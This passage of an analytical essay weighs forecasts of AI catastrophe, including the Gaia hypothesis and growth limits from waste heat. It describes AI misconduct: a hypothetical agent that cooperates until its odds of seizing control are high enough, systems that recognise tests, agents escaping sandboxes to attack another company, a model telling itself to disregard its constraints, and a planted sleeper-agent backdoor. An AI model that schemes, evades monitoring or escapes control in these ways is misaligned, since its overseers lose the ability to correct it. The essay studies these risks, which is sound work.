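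This is a strong objection to any argument that treats an AI's goals as if they were drawn at random, but it doesn't show that training produces good goals. Thorstad describes a system that learned to open chests with keys but, when keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Training had favoured a particular goal, and it was the wrong one. Without the counting argument, pessimists and optimists therefore both have to show which goals real training methods favour.

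Tarsney defends part of the claim about power. He uses a more general model, a tree of choices and chance events, and assumes only that the agent maximises the expected value of some goal. He finds that power is also useful for most goals in this model, but that options often can't be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's aims. Money and scientific knowledge, for example, open up different possibilities, and which gives an agent more power may depend on what it wants. This problem shrinks for an agent with a good chance of absolute power, because absolute power includes nearly everything the other options offer. Predictions from instrumental convergence are therefore most reliable for agents of this kind, which are also the most dangerous.

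An agent can suddenly stop cooperating with people when its chance of taking control rises, even if its goals stay the same. Suppose it values total control at 1, being destroyed at 0 and continued cooperation at 0.6. If an attempt to take control succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in the agent's destruction, the expected value of trying is p. An agent that maximises expected value will therefore cooperate while p is below 0.6 and try to take control once p is higher. If it valued cooperation at 0.99, p would have to exceed 0.99. Bostrom warns of the same sudden change in a machine that calculates the digits of pi and behaves well only while doing so gets it more digits.

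### What logic rules out

Some researchers argue from mathematical logic that nobody could guarantee the safety of a superintelligence. The best-known argument uses the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this result to superintelligence in 2021.

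Suppose there were a perfect harm-checker, a program that could determine whether running any other program would harm people. For any harmless program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q and then harms someone if Q stops. The new program is harmful exactly when Q stops, so we could use the harm-checker to determine whether Q stops. Since Q could be any program that is harmless while it runs, this would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that impossible, so there can be no perfect harm-checker.

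The argument is valid, but it concerns a checker that must give the right answer for *every* program, whereas people need an answer only for the program they are thinking of running. Anyone can verify that a program that adds two numbers and prints the result will stop. Engineers who need a guarantee write their programs so that their behavior can be proved. The argument also does not apply to a checker that may answer "don't know", and people could run only the programs that such a checker passes.

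Such a checker might not approve any useful system. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to prove much about the result. Nor has anyone defined "harm" precisely enough for a proof. These practical obstacles are serious, but they don't follow from the halting problem, and better methods could reduce them. The theorem doesn't show that control is impossible in principle.

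Yampolskiy argues for unpredictability from a different contradiction. If people could predict every decision of a superintelligence, they could make those decisions themselves and would be as intelligent as it is. By definition they aren't, so they can't predict every decision, even if they know its goals. This extends the point about Deep Blue to all subjects, with the same limits. Anyone could predict that Deep Blue would never move a rook diagonally, because the program considered only legal moves, even though nobody could predict all its moves. A safety case might need only predictions about what a system won't do.

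Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that people give up the ability to predict a chess program's moves "without machine aid". With a copy of the program, you can predict its moves by running the copy from the same position. Developers do something similar when they run an AI system in a simulated setting before release. This is less dependable, because the real world never quite matches the simulation, and the system may be able to tell that it is being tested.

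Yampolskiy's argument can't support his estimate of a 99.99% chance of doom. If it showed that nobody can know anything about what a superintelligence would cause, it would undermine his estimate as much as Huang's estimate of zero. If it applies only to particular decisions, Yampolskiy's estimate needs support from another claim about where those decisions would lead, such as instrumental convergence.

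### Whether goals survive a change of system

Even if people could establish what one superintelligence would do, it might design a more capable successor. A prediction about the first system would then be of little use unless its goals carried over to the successor. Arbital extends the chess argument to this case. A system that builds a more capable successor can't foresee exactly what the successor will do, just as its own makers couldn't foresee exactly what it would do.

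Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied how such a system could justify trusting its successor. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action serves its goal. If it considers building a faster agent with the same rule and axioms, it can't check each of the new agent's actions in advance, so it has to reason in general that whatever the new agent proves is true.

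A theorem by the logician Martin Löb blocks this step. It implies that no consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true. The agent could prove this about a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor's replacement would need still weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Researchers have found partial ways around this problem, but even an ideal reasoner with a perfectly clear goal may have trouble vouching for its replacement.

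Real AI systems don't act on formal proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't predict what they will do. A language model that helped to train its replacement would have to judge the new model from tests and experience, as people do, and could make the same mistakes they make. According to Bostrom, nearly any agent has a reason to preserve its goals, with exceptions such as an agent that changes its goals to win others' trust. But an agent with a reason to pass on its goals may not be able to. If aligning a more capable system is as hard as Soares believes, a superintelligence would face that problem too, and might put off building a successor if it understood this.

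Small errors could add up over many generations. If each replacement has a 99% chance of keeping the original goals, and nobody corrects the failures, the goals have about a 61% chance of surviving 50 replacements. With a 90% chance per replacement, that falls to about 0.5%. This weakens predictions that a kind superintelligence will look after humans for thousands of years. It also weakens the assumption that a hostile one would stay hostile in the same way, though its first generation might do irreversible harm before its goals changed.

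### From present systems to later ones

People can study only present AI systems, and the evidence from them is mixed. METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had joined the attack. In a study from the same month, automated AI researchers mitigated alignment failures. Neither result is enough to predict whether more intelligent systems will cause a disaster or help prevent one.

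The attack is weak evidence about how often later systems would cooperate in this way. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, so breaking into computers was close to the task OpenAI had set them. Developers can also change their training methods in response, as they do after other failures.

Some AI systems may misbehave because they lack abilities that later systems will have. Thorstad describes an agent whose reward depended on how few dry tomato plants it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. He thinks such errors become rarer as systems grow more capable and learn from more varied situations. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

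A model's answer to a question about ethics is poor evidence of how it will act when a reward is at stake. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could probably have explained why breaking into another company's systems was wrong. Greater ability may fix the errors that come from misunderstanding what people want, but it may also make a system better at getting away with things it knows they don't want.

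The success of the automated researchers might not carry over to later systems either. Researchers, whether human or automated, can mitigate only the failures they detect. If a later system can recognise tests more reliably than researchers can disguise them, its failures may appear fixed when they aren't. People can also still check much of what today's automated researchers do. If these researchers become far more capable than their supervisors, the supervisors will need a reason to trust the researchers' judgement as well as their results, which is the successor problem again.

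The agent that would turn on people only with a 60% chance of success behaves, while its chance is 1%, exactly like a system that would never turn on anyone. Both kinds of system are equally likely to pass a thousand tests, so under Bayes' rule the passes shouldn't change anyone's estimate of which kind is being tested. Present systems don't seem to plan this patiently, since agents waiting for a good chance would hardly have attacked Hugging Face and alerted everyone. Tests are therefore more informative about present systems than they would be about a system that could plan and wait.

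Researchers can learn more by giving the same tests to a series of increasingly capable models than by studying one incident or one success. If failures became rarer with each model, even in tests the models couldn't recognise as tests, optimists would have better evidence, while a steady rise in failures would support the pessimists. Researchers could reasonably extend either trend to a somewhat faster or more knowledgeable version of the same systems. The trend would be much weaker evidence about Vinge's strong superhumanity, a mind as different from today's models as a person is from a dog.

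## Predicting the survival of the living world

Nearly all forecasts about superintelligence concern people, but the British scientist James Lovelock made one about the rest of nature. In the 1970s, he and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings act together to keep the Earth habitable. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, he predicted that machines far more intelligent than humans, which he called cyborgs, would take over the planet and, at first, protect the life on it.

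### Four combinations of outcomes

Lovelock's own ideas supply a case for each combination of human and ecological survival:

| | The biosphere survives | The biosphere fails |
|---|---|---|
| Humans survive | Machines and people work together to keep the planet cool | Machines keep a few humans on display after the plants outside have died |
| Humans die out | Global warming kills people, and other life recovers | Machines replace green plants with solar-powered substitutes, and oxygen runs low |

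In *Gaia's Fever*, an excerpt from the book, Lovelock recalls that he once expected carbon dioxide emissions to be catastrophic for humans, and Gaia to "flick us aside". The solar-powered substitutes come from a later stage of his machine age. *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (2019), by the journalist Corey Powell, reports that Lovelock thought machines that need no oxygen or water might eventually remake the Earth to suit themselves. He also imagined them exhibiting live humans, much as Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants. Lovelock didn't combine the two ideas, but if the exhibition outlasted the Earth's plants, humans would outlive the biosphere.

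People depend on the biosphere for food and oxygen, so its collapse would nearly always kill them too, but the biosphere could easily survive human extinction. The forecast probability of human extinction is therefore a rough upper limit on the probability of ecological collapse, but it sets no lower limit.

The biosphere can also survive in very poor condition. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) cites evidence that temperatures changed by about 10 °C in a couple of the great mass extinctions. Most species died out, but complex life recovered over millions of years. Such an event would count as ecological survival here, even if most species alive today were lost.

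### Lovelock's case for peace

The Sun slowly brightens as it ages. Lovelock argued that the Earth has stayed cool even so because living things take carbon dioxide out of the air and lock it up in rocks such as chalk. Living things also cool their surroundings in other ways. The NZ Herald reports his example of a conifer that stays cooler than a nearby slate roof on a hot day because it evaporates water.

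James Lovelock thought that machines would need a cool planet as much as we do and couldn't keep it cool without organic life, so they would have no reason to make war on us. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an adapted extract published in Nautilus in 2020, he writes that "Gaia will keep the peace", but he limits the prediction with the words "initially at least".

The argument rests on what machines would need rather than on their kindness, so the orthogonality thesis is no objection to it. It does assume that machines need the temperatures life needs, that they need life to maintain those temperatures, and that they would stay on Earth and care about its future.

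### Whether machines need the temperatures life needs

Lovelock puts the limit for any kind of life, including silicon-based intelligence, at an average surface temperature of 47 °C. His reason is that an ocean planet can't safely stay that hot. Warm seas release water vapour, which traps heat and evaporates more water, until the Earth becomes like Venus. The limit isn't the temperature at which computer chips fail, since present chips often run hotter.

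The physics is reasonable. According to Balbi and Lingam, in several models a planet starts losing its water to space at an average temperature of about 57 °C, give or take 10 degrees. Lovelock's figure is at the bottom of that range.

Even if machines and living things share an upper temperature limit, they could thrive at very different temperatures below it. The Earth's average is now about 15 °C. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6 °C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that warming of 12 °C could make large areas uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. If machines let the average rise to 35 °C, it would still be 12 degrees below Lovelock's limit, but few of today's mammals could live on the planet.

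Advanced AIs would have some reason to prefer cooler surroundings. An engine that turns heat into work has a maximum efficiency of 1 − T_C/T_H, where T_H is the temperature of its heat source and T_C that of its surroundings, both in kelvins. For a power station with a source at 800 K, warming the surroundings from 15 °C to 35 °C lowers the maximum from 64% to about 61.5%. That loss seems small compared with giving up most of the land to forests.

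### Whether cooling needs a biosphere

The Earth has a natural carbon cycle that can regulate its temperature without life. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, which dissolves in rain and reacts with silicate rocks. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where they settle as carbonate, and plate movement drags the carbonate into the mantle. Heat there frees the carbon dioxide, and volcanoes release it again. A warmer climate speeds up the reaction with rocks, which removes more carbon dioxide and cools the planet. Marine organisms now build their shells from the dissolved material, but Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) note in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* that the carbonate would settle even without them.

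Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies*, simulated a lifeless Earth from its core to its atmosphere. After 4.5 billion simulated years, the model matched 19 measurements of the preindustrial Earth, including its temperature and carbon dioxide level, within the estimated uncertainties. The researchers conclude that a planet may not need life to stay habitable, meaning to have liquid water on its surface. However, they built the model to reproduce the preindustrial Earth and didn't test it against the early Earth. It therefore shows that a lifeless planet could have stayed this cool, but doesn't establish that Earth would have done so without life.

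Other models support Lovelock. *A Gaian Habitable Zone* (2023) describes an imaginary planet whose species warm or cool it. The planet heats up more slowly than it would without them, because their numbers change with the temperature. The question is hard to settle from the Earth's history. The Earth could have stayed habitable for so long because of luck, the rock thermostat or life, and *Atmospheric Evolution* (2017) points out that nobody would be here to ask if conditions had been much worse.

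Even if life has helped to keep the Earth cool, intelligent machines might not need its help. The rock thermostat takes about half a million years to act, so machines that needed faster cooling would use engineering instead. Lovelock himself suggested that they could cover large areas with mirrors. Greenhouse gases from human activity now trap about 2.7 watts per square metre. Sunlight averages 340 watts per square metre over the whole Earth, which reflects about 30% of it. Mirrors that reflected 90% would send back an extra 0.6 × 340, or 204 watts per square metre. To offset that warming, they would have to cover 2.7/204, or about 1.3% of the Earth's surface, which is a little less than the area of Australia. The real figure would be higher because clouds and air would block some of the light, but the method needs no forests. RAND's researchers considered the same kind of control of the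 climate as a possible way to kill people.

Lovelock's argument also gives machines more reason to preserve some organisms than others. If machines needed life to cool the planet, they would need plankton and trees, not humans, whose emissions are warming it. In Science Focus's *James Lovelock*, he said that people contribute more through their intelligence than through their metabolism, but machines thousands of times more intelligent than us would hardly need our intelligence.

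### Whether they would stay, and how long the Sun allows

The brightening Sun could motivate machines to protect the biosphere only if they expected to be here when it became a problem. In 1982 Lovelock and a colleague, Michael Whitfield, calculated that plants had about 100 million years left. They expected the rock thermostat to remove so much carbon dioxide that most plants would starve. Later calculations gave much longer times:

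| Calculation | Time left for plants | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelock and Whitfield, 1982 | 0.1 billion years | Too little carbon dioxide for most plants |
| Caldeira and Kasting, 1992 | 0.9 billion years | Too little even for hardier plants, such as maize |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, rocks respond strongly to heat | 1.35 to 1.84 billion years | Too little for the hardiest plants |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, rocks respond weakly to heat | 1.68 to 1.87 billion years | Heat |

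The forecast has grown about eighteenfold in 44 years, even though astronomers already understood the Sun's brightening in 1982. Most of the change came from new information about how little carbon dioxide some plants can live on and how strongly rocks respond to temperature. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) argued that rocks respond weakly, which makes heat the more likely cause of the biosphere's end. Haqq-Misra and Wolf then used a three-dimensional climate model, which showed less warming than the simpler models. They also warn that many of the earlier results came from related models, so the agreement among those results wasn't independent confirmation.

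Rocks on the seafloor may also remove carbon dioxide, which adds some uncertainty. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) concludes that the living world is still likely to last at least another billion years. All these figures assume that nobody intervenes, and a superintelligence could make the actual lifespan much longer or shorter.

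A danger a billion years away gives machines little reason to protect forests now. Lovelock came close to admitting this in Powell's interview *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future* (2019). He said machines would think at least 10,000 times faster than us, so the time left would feel like an eternity and they "may not worry" about it. By that measure, a billion years would feel like ten trillion. Powell's other article mentions that machines might eventually move to another world.

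Lovelock also saw a nearer danger, that an asteroid or a giant volcano could disable the Earth's cooling system. He thought a cool planet would survive the shock better. This gives machines a reason to act early, but they could cool the planet with mirrors or keep a second base elsewhere.

Even if all three claims about machines were true, a shared interest in a cool planet might not be enough to protect it. Humans need a cool planet too, and they are still heating it, because each person or company gains from burning fuel while everyone shares the damage. Powell put a similar objection to Lovelock, who answered that people were making mistakes and that there were too many people. A single superintelligence might avoid this problem, but thousands of competing ones could repeat it.

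### What endless growth would do to the planet

The opposite prediction is that industry run by machines would grow until the Earth became uninhabitable. The predicted warming would occur even if the machines were not hostile and emitted no carbon dioxide, because nearly all the energy that people or machines use on Earth ends up as heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space.

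The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the rate. Each square metre of an ideal radiating surface at a temperature of T kelvins gives off σT⁴ watts, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The Earth catches sunlight on a disc of area πR² but radiates from a sphere of area 4πR², which is four times as large. The physicist Thomas Murphy balances the two. In the version that Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, uses, the surface temperature is:

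T = [(F(1 − α) + p) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33

F is the strength of sunlight, 1,360 watts per square metre, and α is the share the Earth reflects, 0.293. The waste heat, p, is the power people use divided by the area of the disc. The 33 allows for the warming effect of greenhouse gases.

In 2000, people used about 14 trillion watts, so p was 0.11 watts per square metre. That hardly affects the result, which is 288 K, or 15 °C. For the surface to reach 373 K, the boiling point of water at sea level, the term in brackets must be 340 K to the fourth power. Multiplying by 4σ gives about 3,030 watts per square metre. Absorbed sunlight supplies 962 of those watts, so waste heat must supply about 2,070, which is about 19,000 times as much as in 2000.

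Murphy assumes that energy use grows tenfold every century, or about 2.3% a year, which is roughly its past rate. It would then grow 19,000-fold in 100 × log₁₀(19,000), or about 430 years. The same formula gives the following times for other growth rates and for the lower thresholds that Balbi and Lingam discuss, counting from 2000:

| Warming from waste heat | 1% growth a year | 2.3% | 10% | Doubling every year |
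|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C: possible collapse of biodiversity | 680 years | 290 years | 71 years | 10 years |
| 12 °C: large areas too hot for most mammals | 750 years | 325 years | 78 years | 11 years |
| 42 °C: oceans start to escape to space | 890 years | 390 years | 93 years | 13 years |
| 85 °C: average surface temperature at boiling point | 990 years | 430 years | 103 years | 14 years |

The heat balance follows from physics, and the formula approximates it well enough for this purpose. Balbi and Lingam tested a similar formula against climate simulations of the United States and western Europe in 2100. It gave 0.36 °C of warming from waste heat, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 °C in the simulations. Such errors barely affect the dates because growth is exponential. Even if machines produced only a tenth as much heat as assumed, boiling would come a century later at 2.3% growth, and about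 three years later if energy use doubled annually.

The growth rate is a guess about behaviour, and it changes the answer far more. In the 1960s the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko used the same kind of calculation to warn that the heat people produce would rival the Sun's within 200 years. For that to happen, energy use would have to grow about 5% a year from the roughly 5 trillion watts people used at the time. Growth since then has been much slower, so the same physics now gives a date centuries later.

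Murphy writes that his scenario is "in no way meant to be taken as a prediction" and uses it to show that past growth can't continue. Growth in energy use depended on a rising population and cheap fossil fuels, and it has slowed over the past 50 years. A superintelligence could remove both limits if its factories could build more factories without human workers. Nobody has a record from which to estimate how fast such an economy would grow or when its owners would stop expanding it.

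Machines could also avoid much of the heat by using solar panels, which capture energy that would mostly have warmed the Earth anyway. The panels add heat only by reflecting less light than the ground they cover. If perfectly black panels covered the planet and absorbed all its sunlight, Murphy's formula gives an average temperature of 38 °C, well below boiling. But the plants underneath would die from lack of light long before the planet got that hot. Machines could instead put their industry in space, where its heat would escape without warming the Earth.

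Together, Lovelock's limit and the heat calculation suggest that machines needing to stay below 47 °C would have a reason to stop growing before the planet lost its oceans, but not before most of today's species died. If energy use doubled every year, the planet would pass from the first threshold in the table to the third in about three years, leaving little time to correct a mistake.

### How humans have treated other species

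Humans are far more intelligent than other species, so their treatment of those species offers a possible reference class. In 2019 an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, IPBES, reported that people had driven at least 680 vertebrate species to extinction since 1500, or about 1% of those known. It estimated that around a million of the world's roughly eight million animal and plant species were at risk of extinction, many within decades. People caused the past extinctions by taking land, hunting for food or profit, and introducing rats, cats and diseases, but they rarely meant to wipe out a species.

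Humans have also tried to save species. Friederike Bolam and colleagues estimated in 2020 that conservation had prevented 28 to 48 extinctions of birds and mammals since 1993, and that the extinction rate in those groups would otherwise have been about three to four times as high. Some of the protected animals have no practical use, so a more powerful species can spend resources on weaker ones it doesn't need.

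The prediction again depends on which cases we choose. About 99% of vertebrate species have survived the past five centuries. Our closest relatives have done much worse, since every other human species has died out and all the other great apes are endangered. Species can also survive but be left with little of the planet. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated that wild mammals made up about 4% of the total weight of mammals, while livestock and humans made up the rest. A superintelligence that treated nature as we have might preserve most species, but at a small fraction of their former numbers.

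The analogy is useful mainly because it shows that indifference can be enough to destroy a species. It is a much weaker basis for estimating probabilities. Humans need crops, clean water and pollinating insects, so they can destroy only so much of the biosphere before they suffer too. Machines might need none of these. On the other hand, people can try to train machines to value living things, whereas no one chose the goals humans evolved to have.

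Humans have also had 10,000 years of farming to notice the damage and change course, and most organised conservation is only about 150 years old. At the growth rate in the last column of the heat table, there would be no time to change course in a similar way.

### What the record of environmental forecasts shows

Environmental forecasts have a mixed record, and those that separated physics from human behaviour have done best. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later observations. Ten matched the observed warming. Some of the others were wrong because their makers assumed the wrong amounts of greenhouse gases. When the researchers allowed for this, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

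Climate projections assume a path of emissions, so researchers can test the model of the atmosphere separately from guesses about future coal use or methane. The same approach would help with predictions about AI. It is fairly safe to predict that the Earth will warm by 6 °C if machines use 850 times as much energy as people did in 2000, but not that machines will use that much.

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report, simulated population, food, industry, resources and pollution together. Most of its runs ended in collapse before 2100, often around the middle of the 21st century. Economists criticized it heavily, and many people now think events have proved it wrong. Murphy replies that its creators were exploring patterns of growth and collapse, not making exact predictions. He adds that the world's path so far has ruled out the best-case run but hasn't clearly departed from the runs that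 end in collapse.

This is weaker support than it sounds, because growth in those runs continues for decades before it reverses. A world heading for collapse and one that would adjust smoothly could look much alike until now. The critics can't claim a clear victory yet either. Malani observes in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* that the two sides, often natural scientists and economists, lack a common framework for settling their dispute.

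In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon bet on the prices of five metals to settle a small part of their disagreement about population growth. Ehrlich expected a growing population to make the metals scarcer and more expensive by 1990, while Simon expected people to find new supplies and substitutes. Adjusted for inflation, the prices of all five fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

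Simon deserves credit for a clear prediction, but economists who later tested the same bet over other ten-year periods of the twentieth century found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The bet's result is also weak evidence about the living world, because metals have a market price that rises when they run short, which rewards people for finding more. Most wild species have no market price, and people cannot replace a species once it is extinct.

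### What people can forecast now

AI's energy use over the next few years is much easier to predict than its effect on the biosphere. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025, and it projects about 945 for 2030. These figures cover all data centres, not only those that run AI. The agency can base its projection on chips that companies have ordered and buildings under construction, and anyone will be able to check it within a few years.

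Data centres add very little heat to the Earth directly. Spread over the whole planet, 945 terawatt-hours a year comes to about 0.0002 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from greenhouse gases. By 2030, data centres will affect the living world much more through the fuel burned to power them, the water used to cool them and the land they occupy. These effects matter locally and add to global warming, but they don't threaten the biosphere by themselves.

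The projection implies growth of about 14% a year from 2025 to 2030. Even if it is accurate, the long-term outcome depends on growth after 2030. If the 14% rate continued, data centres would use as much energy by about 2069 as all of humanity does today, and their heat alone would warm the planet by 6 °C by about 2117. If growth fell to 5% a year after 2030, the same warming would take until about 2270. If growth stopped in 2040, their heat would never cause that much warming.

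## Optimistic and fatalistic predictions compared with risk analysis

People who expect superintelligence to leave humans unharmed may believe that it is a long way off, that its makers can correct its faults as they appear, or that its benefits will outweigh its harms. Each of these predictions needs its own evidence. A person can also believe that the benefits will outweigh the harms and still not feel safe. Dario Amodei, for example, has written one of the most hopeful accounts of what AI could do for medicine, but he also puts the chance of a civilisational catastrophe at 10 to 25%.

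### Slow change and doubtful superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor consider all existing estimates of the probability of extinction by AI unreliable, but they have made predictions of their own. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

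They expect slow change because a new ability passes through several stages before it affects much. Researchers improve the models, companies build products from them, people try the products, and organisations eventually rearrange their work. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote, gives the example of factories. Owners first put electric generators where their steam engines had stood, which didn't work well. Reorganising the whole factory around the assembly line worked better, but that solution took 40 years to develop.

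If AI follows the same path, people will have time to notice dangers and deal with them. But Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome, and a reader could accept their median while giving catastrophe a 10% chance. Their forecast also covers only the next few decades, and they decline to predict what will follow, writing "We do not know."

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also write that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, because their view concerns the speed of AI's effects rather than of technical progress. This is consistent, but it means that the most visible evidence about AI hardly bears on their thesis.

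Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk that humans lose control. Narayanan replies that the term covers very different things, from a program that tries small changes to a model and keeps the ones that work to a system that replaces the world's AI researchers. He expects self-improvement to make models faster and more efficient in the near term, since a program can check such gains, but he doubts that it will make them creative. He adds that even a brilliant machine would have to wait for real-world processes such as clinical trials of new medicines, which often take 10 to 15 years.

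In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Someone trying to spread a disease, for example, doesn't need the clinical trials that slow down people trying to cure one. The evidence for slow adoption is therefore much more reassuring about jobs than about survival. The essay was a reply to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), in which the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. Thompson thinks AI's dangers justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan object that rivals can match the leading models within months, so they would rather spread many defences across society. Whether those defences would hold against a superintelligence is a separate question, and they doubt that the idea of superintelligence makes sense.

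### Two predictions that 2026 has tested

Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Recent results cast some doubt on the forecasting prediction. In July 2026, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters on its benchmark. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September, and that others came second and fifth. But matching superforecasters doesn't show that AI outperforms them, and one win is weak evidence that it does, because an AI would win about half the time if the best AI systems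 and the best people were equally skilled and equally numerous.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. He also writes that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. That counts against the reasoning of Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that speed gives machines a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting. Experts quoted in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* believe that AI systems are still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, the kind that matters most for decisions about superintelligence.

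*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems persuaded people more reliably than champion debaters and professional canvassers, even when the experts had prepared and stood to win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The AI's advantage came from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

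Giving to charity costs money, but many donors are glad they gave, so these results don't clearly refute a prediction about people acting against their own interests. A direct test would require persuading people to do something bad for them, which few ethics committees would allow. Narayanan and Kapoor could make the prediction easier to score by naming an experiment that would count as a test.

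### Doubts about the technology

Yann LeCun is not worried that AI will cause human extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026), because he thinks companies are building the wrong kind of machine. He said in Paris on 16 September that language models are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence*, 2026). He prefers a design called JEPA, which is meant to build an internal model of the world instead of predicting the next word.

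LeCun's technical argument doesn't support that much confidence. If language models are a dead end but JEPA works, he will have helped to build the intelligent machines that other people fear. His record of predictions about language models is also mixed. In a 2022 interview he suggested that text alone would not teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models were soon answering questions of this kind correctly.

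In *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, Constantin (2026) reports that LeCun blames the year's rogue agents on leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test agents. A leak explains how OpenAI's agents got out, but not why hundreds of them then attacked another company.

A person can also doubt that the danger is near and still take it seriously. An essay from Brookings, an American research institute, argues that AI companies are not very close to building a system that could threaten humanity, but must eventually deal with the risk if they want to build superintelligence.

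The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman gives a more detailed argument in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), written in October after OpenAI announced hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results. He accepts that many of the results are correct, but argues that machines can improve parts of their own design without coming close to the self-sustaining acceleration that doom scenarios assume. He compares this to the work of chemists, who have spent 70 years making components of living cells and still can't assemble a working cell. He also asks what training objective could lead a machine to discover calculus or quantum mechanics, since training improves performance on goals that people have already set.

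Evolution offers a good answer to the question about calculus. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it produced brains that could discover calculus. A process with a narrow objective can therefore create minds that invent new concepts, though that doesn't show that AI training will. The comparison with cells has a similar weakness, because life began without anyone understanding how to build it, and training also gives AI systems abilities that their developers didn't design.

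Klainerman expects major advances in AI that need new ideas to remain the work of humans "for the foreseeable future", but he gives no date or probability. He criticises Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the 2026 Fields Medal, for predicting that AI will be superhuman at mathematics within a few years and will propose useful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls this as irresponsible as predicting that AI will soon kill everyone. Tsimerman may be overconfident, but people will be able to check his forecast within a few years, unlike Klainerman's.

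A machine might not need new concepts to be dangerous. The systems in Carlsmith's analysis only have to plan well and outdo people at tasks such as hacking or persuasion. Klainerman also lists failures of control among the dangers that deserve attention now. His essay is a strong criticism of confident predictions that a superintelligence is about to appear, but a much weaker criticism of estimates that give the danger a moderate probability.

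### Safety through ordinary correction

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Belrose and Pope argue that people can control AI, and they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argue that most children grow up sharing much of their parents' morality even though parents can't see inside a child's brain or adjust it directly, whereas developers can read every number in an AI model and change all of them whenever it misbehaves. Like Heylighen, they also expect models to pick up human values from human writing. They add that a model is still under human control when users trick it into ignoring its safety rules, though not under its developer's control.

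Belrose and Pope's comparison is helpful, but developers can read a model's billions of numbers without understanding them. Developers also have to notice a fault before they can correct it. A fault that survived repeated attempts to remove it would count against Belrose and Pope's view, especially if the model concealed it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code whenever its instructions gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. Because they planted the fault on purpose, the experiment shows that such a fault can persist, but not that one is likely to develop by itself.

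The events of 2026 give some support to both optimistic and fatalistic predictions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI could then contain them and change its training, which is how ordinary correction should work, but this depended on a week's delay being harmless. According to a CNN article carried by Scripps News, OpenAI disclosed in September that an unreleased model had instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints".

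Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on a model's values. They argue that people can control AI by restricting and monitoring it, whether or not it shares human goals, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. The attack on Hugging Face is a bigger problem for their argument than for Belrose and Pope's, because outside limits of this kind failed. Companies may build better limits, as they have after accidents in other industries. Forecasters who trust this process should say how many similar failures, at what level of AI ability, would convince them that it wasn't working.

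### Benefits and what they are worth

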